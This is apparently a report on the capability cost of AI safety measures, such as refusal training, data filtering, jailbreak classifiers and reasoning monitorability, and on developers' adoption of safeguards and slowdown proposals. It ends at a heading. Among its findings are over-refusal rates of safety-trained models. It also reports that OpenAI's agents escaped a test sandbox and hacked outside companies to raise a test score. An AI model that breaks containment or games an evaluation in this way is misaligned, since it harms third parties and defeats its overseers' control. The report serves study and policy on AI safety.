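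Some safer configurations resemble reactor fuel more than others because they are harder to reverse. Refusals and access limits are settings that a developer can change at any time. If a model was trained without dangerous material, its developer would have to train it further to add the missing knowledge, which takes computing that an inspector might detect. A commitment to filter training data could therefore be easier to monitor over time, although methods for proving what a model was trained on still need research.

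## Experiments on AI models: what safety measures cost in capability

In published experiments, safety measures reduced AI models' capability by between zero and about 31 percentage points. The largest losses came from a crude way of training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Filtering dangerous biology out of the training data barely changed a model's general test scores. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, cut the extra computing one safeguard needs from about 24% to about 1% in roughly a year. No one has yet measured the loss for systems that do not act on their own, one of the most restrictive proposals.

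### A worked example of the safety tax

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which makes it better at mathematics and science. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) further trained a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 1,000 harmful questions with safe answers. In one version, every example had the same few words of reasoning followed by a refusal. In another, the examples had long reasoning followed by a safe answer. The researchers then tested the model on three sets of difficult mathematics and science problems and on 1,000 harmful questions it had not seen.

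| Stage of training | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long, safe reasoning | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The safety tax for each version, before minus after, is:

short refusals: 63.4 − 32.5 = 30.9 points

long, safe reasoning: 63.4 − 56.3 = 7.1 points

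The short refusals stopped nearly all the harmful answers, but they left the model worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. The longer examples weakened its reasoning much less, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions.

This is probably close to a worst case. The safety training included no ordinary reasoning problems to help the model keep its skills, and it took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model inspired the experiment, instead combined safety training with further work on reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had earlier found that the longer examples improved reasoning on some tests, whereas Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs.

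The safety gain is also hard to interpret. One of the harmful questions Huang and colleagues give as an example is a request for a Spanish swear word. Refusing such questions is weak evidence that a model would refuse to help someone make a weapon.

### An attempt to remove the tax

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make reasoning models safer without this loss. Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, their method computes one change that would make the model safer and another that would make it better at reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that would harm reasoning.

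For example, in a model with only two parameters, the safety change might be (3, −1) and the reasoning change (0, 1). The −1 would undo progress in reasoning, so the method replaces the safety change with (3, 0). The model keeps most of the safety improvement, and to a first approximation its reasoning does not suffer. Each step still leaves a small error that grows with the square of the step size, so the method limits the loss of reasoning ability but does not guarantee that it is zero.

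Sun and colleagues tested the method on three smaller versions of DeepSeek's R1. The safety column below gives the share of safe responses to WildJailbreak, a collection of prompts that includes attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training. General ability is the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge.

| Model size (parameters) | Safe responses, before and after | General ability, before and after | Change in ability |
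|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 56% → 98% | 45.9 → 47.4 | +1.5 |
| 7 billion | 53% → 98% | 65.5 → 64.8 | −0.7 |
| 14 billion | 56% → 100% | 73.4 → 73.8 | +0.5 |

These changes are small enough to be noise. One of the five tests has only 30 problems, so a single extra correct answer would have cancelled the 7-billion-parameter model's loss. However, that model's average includes a six-point fall on one of the coding tests. Sun and colleagues also trained the full R1, with 671 billion parameters, on 1,024 processors. Its score for safe reasoning nearly doubled, from 38 to 73, while its score on a broad knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

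Sun and colleagues describe the tax as effectively eliminated. That is roughly right for reasoning, but the safer model also refused more harmless requests. In their test of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused about 5% and the safer model refused 22%, even after extra training to reduce such mistakes. Without that training, it refused 48%. Ordinary users would see a lower rate because they ask fewer borderline questions, but some of the tax has shifted from reasoning to helpfulness, which the formula doesn't include.

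### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also prevent a model from learning dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on different selections of text. A simple program flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of all documents in the main training stage. In a less strict version, a small AI model reviewed the flagged documents in the final training stage and put back those that looked harmless.

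| Filter | Score on threat-related biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict throughout | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict, then gentler in the final stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |

Guessing would give a score of about 25% on the biology questions, so both filters removed most of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The strict filter lowered capability scores by about half a point. The gentler filter raised them, but almost all of the improvement came from one reading test, so it is weak evidence that filtering makes models better. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

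The protection also lasted when O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology. The filtered models withstood over ten times as much of this retraining as models with the best existing safeguards added after initial training. This is most useful for open-weight models, whose developers can't prevent retraining. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds with a search tool or that a user gives it.

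Specialists are the most likely to lose from filtering. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college questions to check whether filtering had preserved harmless biology knowledge, but they left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap too much with the knowledge they wanted to remove. A virologist might therefore find the filtered model much less useful than a half-point drop in score suggests.

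### Adding examples of well-behaved AI

*Alignment Pretraining* describes an experiment in which researchers added training text rather than removing it. They used AI models to write millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text for a separate model with 6.9 billion parameters.

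The researchers then gave both models thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable action and one misaligned action, such as deceiving its developers. The model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources the added documents didn't cover, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first assistant chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the second 9%.

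Adding the documents lowered the model's average score on seven tests by two to four points. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this minimal, but the ordinary model scored only 49%, so four points is about 8% of its score. When the researchers added the documents throughout training, the model lost 11 points each on tests of elementary science and physical common sense, but none on a test of following instructions.

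Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training reduced the average capability loss from four points to two. The finished assistant chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% when the documents were included throughout training. A developer might therefore get most of the benefit without retraining a model from the beginning. But the researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance. The models also only had to choose the better of two written options, which is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

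### Guarding a model that is already in use

Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block those that look dangerous. The classifiers are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and they cover requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow.

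Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a defense against jailbreaks. The first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by outside testers, but it refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing. In an automated test, an improved version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It raised computing costs by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. The increase in refusals was too small to distinguish from chance.

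*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared four later systems. The computing column below shows only the computing used by the safeguard, with the older design set at 100.

| Design | Computing | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks questions and answers separately | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Checks them together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
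| Cheap check first, full check if suspicious | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| First check uses the model's own internal signals | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Checking questions and answers together found attacks that made sense only when read as a whole, such as an answer that used "food flavorings" as code for chemicals. It halved the rate of weaknesses but took 50% more computing. The final design is safer still by this measure and needs only about a fortieth as much computing. Comparing only the first two systems would therefore have wrongly suggested that better protection requires more computing. The final design's first check adds almost no computing because it reuses signals the model already produces while writing, and only about 5.5% of traffic goes on to a classifier that needs more.

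The fall in computing overhead is the clearest evidence that research can reduce a safety tax, much as denser fuels reduced the loss of flux in research reactors. The other improvements are less certain. Testers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts on the final system and five in 569,000 on the previous one, so the difference in safety could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports that wrongful refusals fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of refusals on live traffic, the rate fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The refusal rate was already so low that either reduction would make little difference to most users.

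### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

People or other AI systems can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps to look for deception or cheating. This works only if the steps show enough of how the model reached its answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that reading the steps was usually much more effective than watching only a model's actions and final answers.

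The same research found a trade-off between a model's size and how easy it is to monitor. A smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and an overseer can learn more from the smaller model's reasoning. The developer needs more computing power for each answer and accepts slightly lower capability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI trained each model only once and measured capability in mathematics, science and coding. It did not count the extra time a user might wait for an answer. For a company selling a chatbot or a coding tool, that delay could matter more than a small drop in test scores.

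### Systems that do not act on their own

Nobody has yet measured how much capability Scientist AI, a proposed system that would answer questions without pursuing goals, would give up for safety. Bengio and colleagues described it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a way to speed up research and as a check on other AI systems. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is developing it.

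A later paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives a mathematical case for the design's safety. The system can answer a question directly, or sample several possible explanations and average over them, which presumably takes more computing. The mathematics covers only the honesty of the answers, so developers cannot use it to estimate how well the system would write software or design a drug.

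In July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing power from the chip company NVIDIA, which LawZero called essential for training and evaluating the core components at scale. Be Giant's November 2026 article *How to keep AI in check?* still describes the system as under construction.

In the closest experiment so far, *Latent Coherence* (2026) examines whether ordinary models already have a kind of consistency that Scientist AI's training is supposed to produce. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of a storm, an 80% chance that a flight is late if there is a storm, and a 10% chance if there isn't. When asked directly for the chance that the flight will be late, it should answer 31% (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 10%). A test like this can measure how far ordinary models are from one of Scientist AI's goals, but not how much capability they would lose by reaching it.

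To measure how much capability is lost, somebody would have to train a Scientist AI and an ordinary model with the same data and computing power, then compare them. Until then, Dung and Mai's expectation that such systems would be substantially less capable remains a judgement. Reactor engineers, by contrast, could calculate the loss of neutron flux years before the new fuel was ready.

### Do cheaper measures give less safety?

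If the measures that reduced capability least also always improved safety least, research into limiting the capability loss would mostly produce weaker safety measures. Huang and colleagues' results partly support this worry. They repeated their experiment on two other reasoning models built from the same starting model, and tested all three on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions.

| Model | Safety training | Points lost on GPQA | Fall in harmful answers (points) |
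|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | Short refusals | 23.2 | 59.6 |
| s1.1 | Long, safe reasoning | 7.1 | 29.6 |
| DeepSeek | Short refusals | 15.2 | 44.4 |
| DeepSeek | Long, safe reasoning | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| LIMO | Short refusals | 14.6 | 28.3 |
| LIMO | Long, safe reasoning | 8.1 | −1.0 |

For each model, the training that prevented more harmful answers also lowered the science score more. When the DeepSeek model lost only one point, it still gave harmful answers to 42% of the questions. But the score can also drop without any gain in safety. Training on the longer examples lowered the LIMO model's score by eight points and made the model slightly more harmful.

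The pattern disappears when the methods differ more. Sun and colleagues compared their method with five others on the same 7-billion-parameter model. Theirs had the best average safety score and lowered general ability by 0.7 points. The others lowered it by 2.0 to 5.6 points, and the one with the lowest safety score lowered it the most. Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

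The two sets of results make sense if developers choose both which safety method to use and how heavily to apply it. Applying the same method more heavily tends to improve safety and damage capability, while switching to a better method can improve both. Anthropic's later classifier design, for example, had much less overhead than its earlier one.

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of the safety tax back to 2021 and describes several remedies, such as freezing the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, merging models was one of the best earlier remedies, but a slight loss remained.

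This progress has mostly concerned measures that stop a model from saying or knowing something. It is weaker evidence about measures that limit what a system may do, because a ban on autonomous action deliberately removes a useful ability. Better training can't restore that ability without also removing the safeguard.

### Can safety pay for itself?

Some researchers expect safety and capability to rise together. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compared 32 models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. It attributes this to their ability to reason and reflect on their own answers. If that is right, a developer that improves its model's reasoning also makes the model somewhat safer.

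Huang and colleagues found the opposite when they looked at reasoning training alone, which raised the share of harmful answers from 17% to 60%. The most likely explanation is that reasoning can help a model recognize harmful requests, but only with safety training. The ranking of 32 models can't separate the effects of reasoning and safety training, because developers differ in both how they teach reasoning and how much safety training they do.

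The evidence for readable reasoning is better. OpenAI found that models which reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and longer reasoning often improves their answers too. Research had also suggested that models' reasoning becomes more informative early in the training that makes them better at it. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested this on several families of models and found that the improvement depends heavily on the training data, so a developer can't count on it.

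A safeguard can also pay for itself by letting a developer sell a model it would otherwise have to hold back. Anthropic's policy allows it to release models that could help people make weapons only if it can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Adding 1% to the computing bill is a small price for being able to sell such a model. But this benefit depends on a rule, which Anthropic imposed on itself, and a rival without the rule would save the 1%. The effect also resembles risk compensation in the race models, since a better safeguard leads to the release of a more dangerous system.

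### What short tests miss

The models studied by O'Brien and colleagues and in *Alignment Pretraining* are far smaller and weaker than the leading commercial systems. Sun and colleagues did study a model with 671 billion parameters, but the changes in capability across their four model sizes show no clear trend. We therefore can't safely assume that the loss of capability shrinks or stays the same as models grow.

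Most of the tests also consist of separate questions with short answers, so they may understate the loss on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 61% of such tasks. At 98%, it will finish about 36%. Lowering accuracy on each step by one point therefore lowers the completion rate by about 25 points, although a model that can notice and correct its mistakes would lose less.

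Delay can make an AI system less useful even when the quality of its work doesn't change. If an agent has to stop 40 times for a person's approval, and each approval takes 15 minutes, the work arrives ten hours later. The tax, as usually measured by the difference in test scores, is still zero. A system that may give advice but not carry it out could also match an ordinary model on every science and mathematics question above and still be of little use to a customer who wanted the job done overnight.

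## Observed conduct: which safety measures AI developers adopt

Leading AI developers publish safety plans, filter dangerous requests and have begun to admit outside evaluators. They have been much less willing to slow down. OpenAI paused training after a security incident, and Anthropic held back one of its strongest models, but each was responding to a particular danger. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a general slowdown in September 2026, the company committed unilaterally only to admitting evaluators.

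| Measure | What the developer gives up | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety plan | Staff time | 16 companies promised this in Seoul in 2024 |
| Filtering requests | Some computing power and some legitimate requests | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Admitting outside evaluators | Some control over its secrets | Anthropic, autumn 2026 |
| Restricting a strong model | Sales | Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 |
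| Pausing training | Time | OpenAI, July 2026 |
| Refusing a customer's terms | A contract | Anthropic and the Pentagon, early 2026 |

The order is approximate because companies rarely publish how much they lose by adopting a measure. It broadly fits the adoption inequality, which predicts that developers will accept small losses well before large ones.

### Safety plans and their escape clauses

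At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below a limit they had set. Publishing a document is enough to keep the first promise, but a company might have to withhold its main product to keep the second. Two of the leading signatories have since loosened their own rules on when to halt development or deployment.

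OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risk had changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it could not ensure adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping would do little good if less careful developers carried on.

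That argument is partly right. In Gan's race model, a company acting alone reduces the risk, but much less than a common limit would.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI regulation, graded seven developers. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep human-level AI under control. A campaign group sets a demanding standard, but the developers themselves describe controlling such AI as the most serious problem.

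A good plan also depends on managers who act on warnings. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Filters, evaluators and a model held back

Anthropic has filtered requests about biological and similar weapons since it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI added comparable safeguards for biology that July. Anthropic's latest filter design needs only about 1% more computing, so its adoption is unsurprising.

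Admitting evaluators is a bigger concession. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that each leading company give an outside team the same kind of access an employee has. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how models are trained and how the finished models behave. Amodei compares this to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the arrangement without waiting for its rivals, and had started working with embedded evaluators by November. Because the arrangement is voluntary, however, a company can presumably end it, whereas a bank can't remove its supervisors.

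Holding back a model means giving up sales. In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, was too dangerous for general release. Five months later, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported that a new open-weight model from Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools at a comparable level. Zhipu, a Chinese company, was one of the 16 that had made the Seoul promises.

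Anthropic's restraint therefore delayed wide access to these abilities by about five months. The delay was useful if software makers spent it repairing flaws. It doesn't prove that Anthropic would make a similar sacrifice for a long period, or that safety was its only reason, since a company short of chips may also hesitate to offer a very large model to everyone.

### A pause and a lost customer

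On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training.

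The race models disagree about whether a limited disaster would slow developers down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that it would not, and so far that prediction looks more accurate. Altman spoke in favour of pacing soon after the incident, but on 29 September OpenAI launched a range of products that Basu describes as making AI more persistent, capable and independent.

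The Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Here a customer penalized a developer for its restrictions, so the outside incentive in the adoption inequality was negative. Google and OpenAI were negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Staff can push in the other direction, and nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed a letter urging their employers to resist the same demands.

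### How long a lead lasts

A developer that slows down alone risks being overtaken, and the risk depends on how far ahead it is. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher and writer Sebastian Raschka compared the release date of each major open-weight model with the date when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability.

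| Open-weight model | Days behind when released |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

As of 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses different measures, puts the usual gap at about four months.

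If the leading developer alone held back its next model for 90 days while everyone else kept their current pace, a lead of 93 days would almost vanish. The lead would probably shrink by less than that, because followers learn from the leader and would have less to copy if it slowed down. The House committee cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and reproduce their abilities. Raschka's comparison also leaves out private models, and a company's lead inside its own laboratory may be longer.

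### Cheap models with removable safeguards

Losing the lead matters because many customers don't insist on the best model. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, have used Chinese open-weight models for tasks such as customer assistance and coding. The House committee investigated all three and concluded that American businesses choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customize and competitive with leading American systems. Mozilla calculated in September that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60% of the price.

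A safety measure that raises the price of a closed model, or makes it refuse more requests, gives some of these customers another reason to leave. Makers of medical isotopes had the same problem when hospitals could still buy the cheaper product made with HEU.

A closed model's developer can also keep its safeguards in place, but nobody can do this for a model that users run on their own computers. The House committee says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. It also cites public reports that an attacker carried out a series of breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October 2026, using an open-source hacking tool running on a model from China's DeepSeek. Filtering the training data would help more than refusals, since O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models withstood much more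 retraining.

The United States has responded by competing. Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation to promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones. The House committee's report recommends an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

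Such a purchasing rule would favor models based on where they were made. It might reduce the risk of hidden Chinese influence, but users can strip the safeguards from American open-weight models too. A rule meant to encourage safer configurations would have to favor, for example, models trained without dangerous material.

Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights, but replied that it had never advocated banning them. Willison (2026) reports that it wanted a narrower measure, a crackdown on large-scale distillation (training one model on another's answers). A crackdown would help protect the public if copied models have weaker safeguards, and it would also protect Anthropic's lead.

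### Pledges, codes and state laws

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the latest voluntary pledge. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page document, which calls for outside evaluators, independent board oversight and other internal controls. President Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

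On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set the first deadlines under the accord, which remains nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for controls and reviews by company boards are due in January, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports. Even a diligent auditor may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

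The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on makers of general-purpose models. Signing a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives them a straightforward way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act, so it avoids less than it would by refusing a stand-alone pledge. The signatures are weak evidence that the code changed companies' behaviour, because the signatories may have been the companies already following most of it.

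California's SB 53 turns part of the earlier voluntary practice into law. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law, which the governor signed in December 2025, requires them to report within 72 hours.

California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors in September. A $1 million fine can make it worthwhile to file a report on time, but it would hardly influence a decision to delay a major model. Bad publicity or the loss of a customer might matter more.

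The federal government also reviews leading models before release. In July, Hess (2026) noted in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that officials called the review voluntary, but that it was unclear whether companies could refuse in practice. That doubt probably makes developers more likely to comply than the review's legal status suggests, because a developer that expects trouble for refusing will treat the review as mandatory.

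### Three federal bills

Three proposals in Congress would go further (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What it adds | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
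| FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Approval required before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Government safety standards, and liability for what models do unintentionally to third parties | Yes |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would directly change a developer's incentives. In the earlier example of five AI companies, each bore only $3 million of the $30 million in harm that its safety measure prevented. If the law made each company pay for at least $10 million of that harm, each would adopt the $10 million measure without a subsidy. Liability works only for harms that a court can trace to a developer and the developer can afford to pay for, so it would do little about a global catastrophe.

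The SAFE AI Act would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the regulator could in effect ban fully automated AI research. A reactor licence has no equivalent limit on growth, because a reactor's power hardly changes from year to year.

The SAFE AI Act's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If Congress passed the Act in January 2027, the delayed measures would begin in about July 2028. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within 6–12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. The forecast may be wrong, but if it is right, those measures would start too late to help. The Act is also only a discussion draft, with one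 Republican backer.

### The attempt at joint restraint

Employees made the first large appeal for joint restraint in 2026. They published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape. In it, they asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and by early August there were 1,324 signatures.

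*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's response that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that the company hoped to contribute to tools for doing so. OpenAI supported preparing for a slowdown but did not agree to begin one. Operators of high-performance reactors similarly agreed to convert once a suitable fuel existed.

Amodei's September essay called for an immediate slowdown because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and because the OpenAI incident showed how a group of agents could pursue a goal that nobody had given them. Companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe and have outsiders confirm it. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

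The plan had three steps: each company would admit evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic took the first step alone. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company in an assurance problem would reason this way, because it is willing to slow down if the others do. Evaluators give each company some evidence of what the others are doing.

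In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. One idea was to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejected a complete pause as neither feasible nor desirable, and said that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following the framework voluntarily.

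### Antitrust and the charge of regulatory capture

Companies that agree on a slowdown risk breaking competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products usually harms customers. Amodei acknowledged in September that some forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Associated Press reported that month that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement.

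Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share safety research, but it would protect them less if they agreed on a speed limit, the part of the plan that most affects customers. A limit imposed by law would avoid this problem because it would not require an agreement between companies.

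Critics suspect that the companies want rules that serve their own interests. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that froze everyone's position would benefit the leader most. The proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026).

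The best evidence for the critics is a draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers and Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it arguably makes the release of a dangerous model harder to stop. Amodei asks for considerably more in his November outline, which includes speed limits. If Anthropic lobbies for the outline, the charge of capture will be harder to sustain, although a sincere proposal can still favour the company that makes it.

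### China and the supply of chips

American companies often cite Chinese competition as a reason not to slow down. According to the House committee, China's State Council has directed that the country build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with ties that make customers dependent. These passages support the view that China wants market share, but the committee selected them while arguing for tougher policy.

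Other Chinese documents show more concern about safety. In November 2026 an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that leading models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay does not commit the government to anything, and Zhipu released its model's weights despite the Seoul promises. The US and Chinese governments have at least agreed on a small measure, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and Amodei's November essay welcomes the White House's steps to set it up.

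The United States has some leverage because it restricts exports of advanced AI chips. It used similar leverage under the Schumer Amendment, which let reactor operators keep receiving HEU if they agreed to convert. Amodei would keep the chip controls in place while seeking coordination with China. Under that approach, a Chinese developer that adopted a safeguard would receive no more chips than one that refused, so the controls might slow both without encouraging either to be safer.

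Smuggling weakens the controls further. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about allegations that its chips had been diverted to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang denied knowing about any diversion. A supplier can't make access to its chips conditional on how a developer uses them if it doesn't know where the chips have gone.

### Would developers have acted anyway?

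Amodei argues that voluntary measures spread through a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down about the safety practice that made them choose Anthropic. Amodei writes that after a few recruits have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, a safety measure helps a developer attract staff, which partly offsets the measure's drawbacks, and rivals copy it for the same reason.

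It would also mean that companies mainly adopt the measures that recruits and customers notice. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The company benefits if people believe this, and outsiders can't observe what it would have earned otherwise.

Other apparent sacrifices are just as hard to interpret. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The company was reportedly raising money from private investors at the time, so it may not have given up much by waiting. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is better evidence, because the company kept its restrictions even though the Pentagon had penalized it and rivals stood to gain the work. But it is a single case, and the restrictions limited what a customer could do with a model, not how capable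 the model was.

Hiring the auditors due by 31 December won't settle the question either, since a company can do so without changing its plans. A more informative test will be how the companies respond the first time an auditor objects to a model that is ready to sell.

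## Comparative studies: does the reactor case carry over to AI?

Reactor conversion is a good guide to why a developer might refuse a safer configuration, but it is much less useful for judging how quickly developers could adopt one or whether adoption by most of them would be enough.

Scholars have often compared AI with nuclear technology, but they have mostly studied bombs, treaties and power stations. No published study appears to have drawn lessons for AI from reactor conversion, or to have criticized that comparison, so most of the objections below come from critics of nuclear comparisons in general.

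### What scholars have drawn from nuclear history

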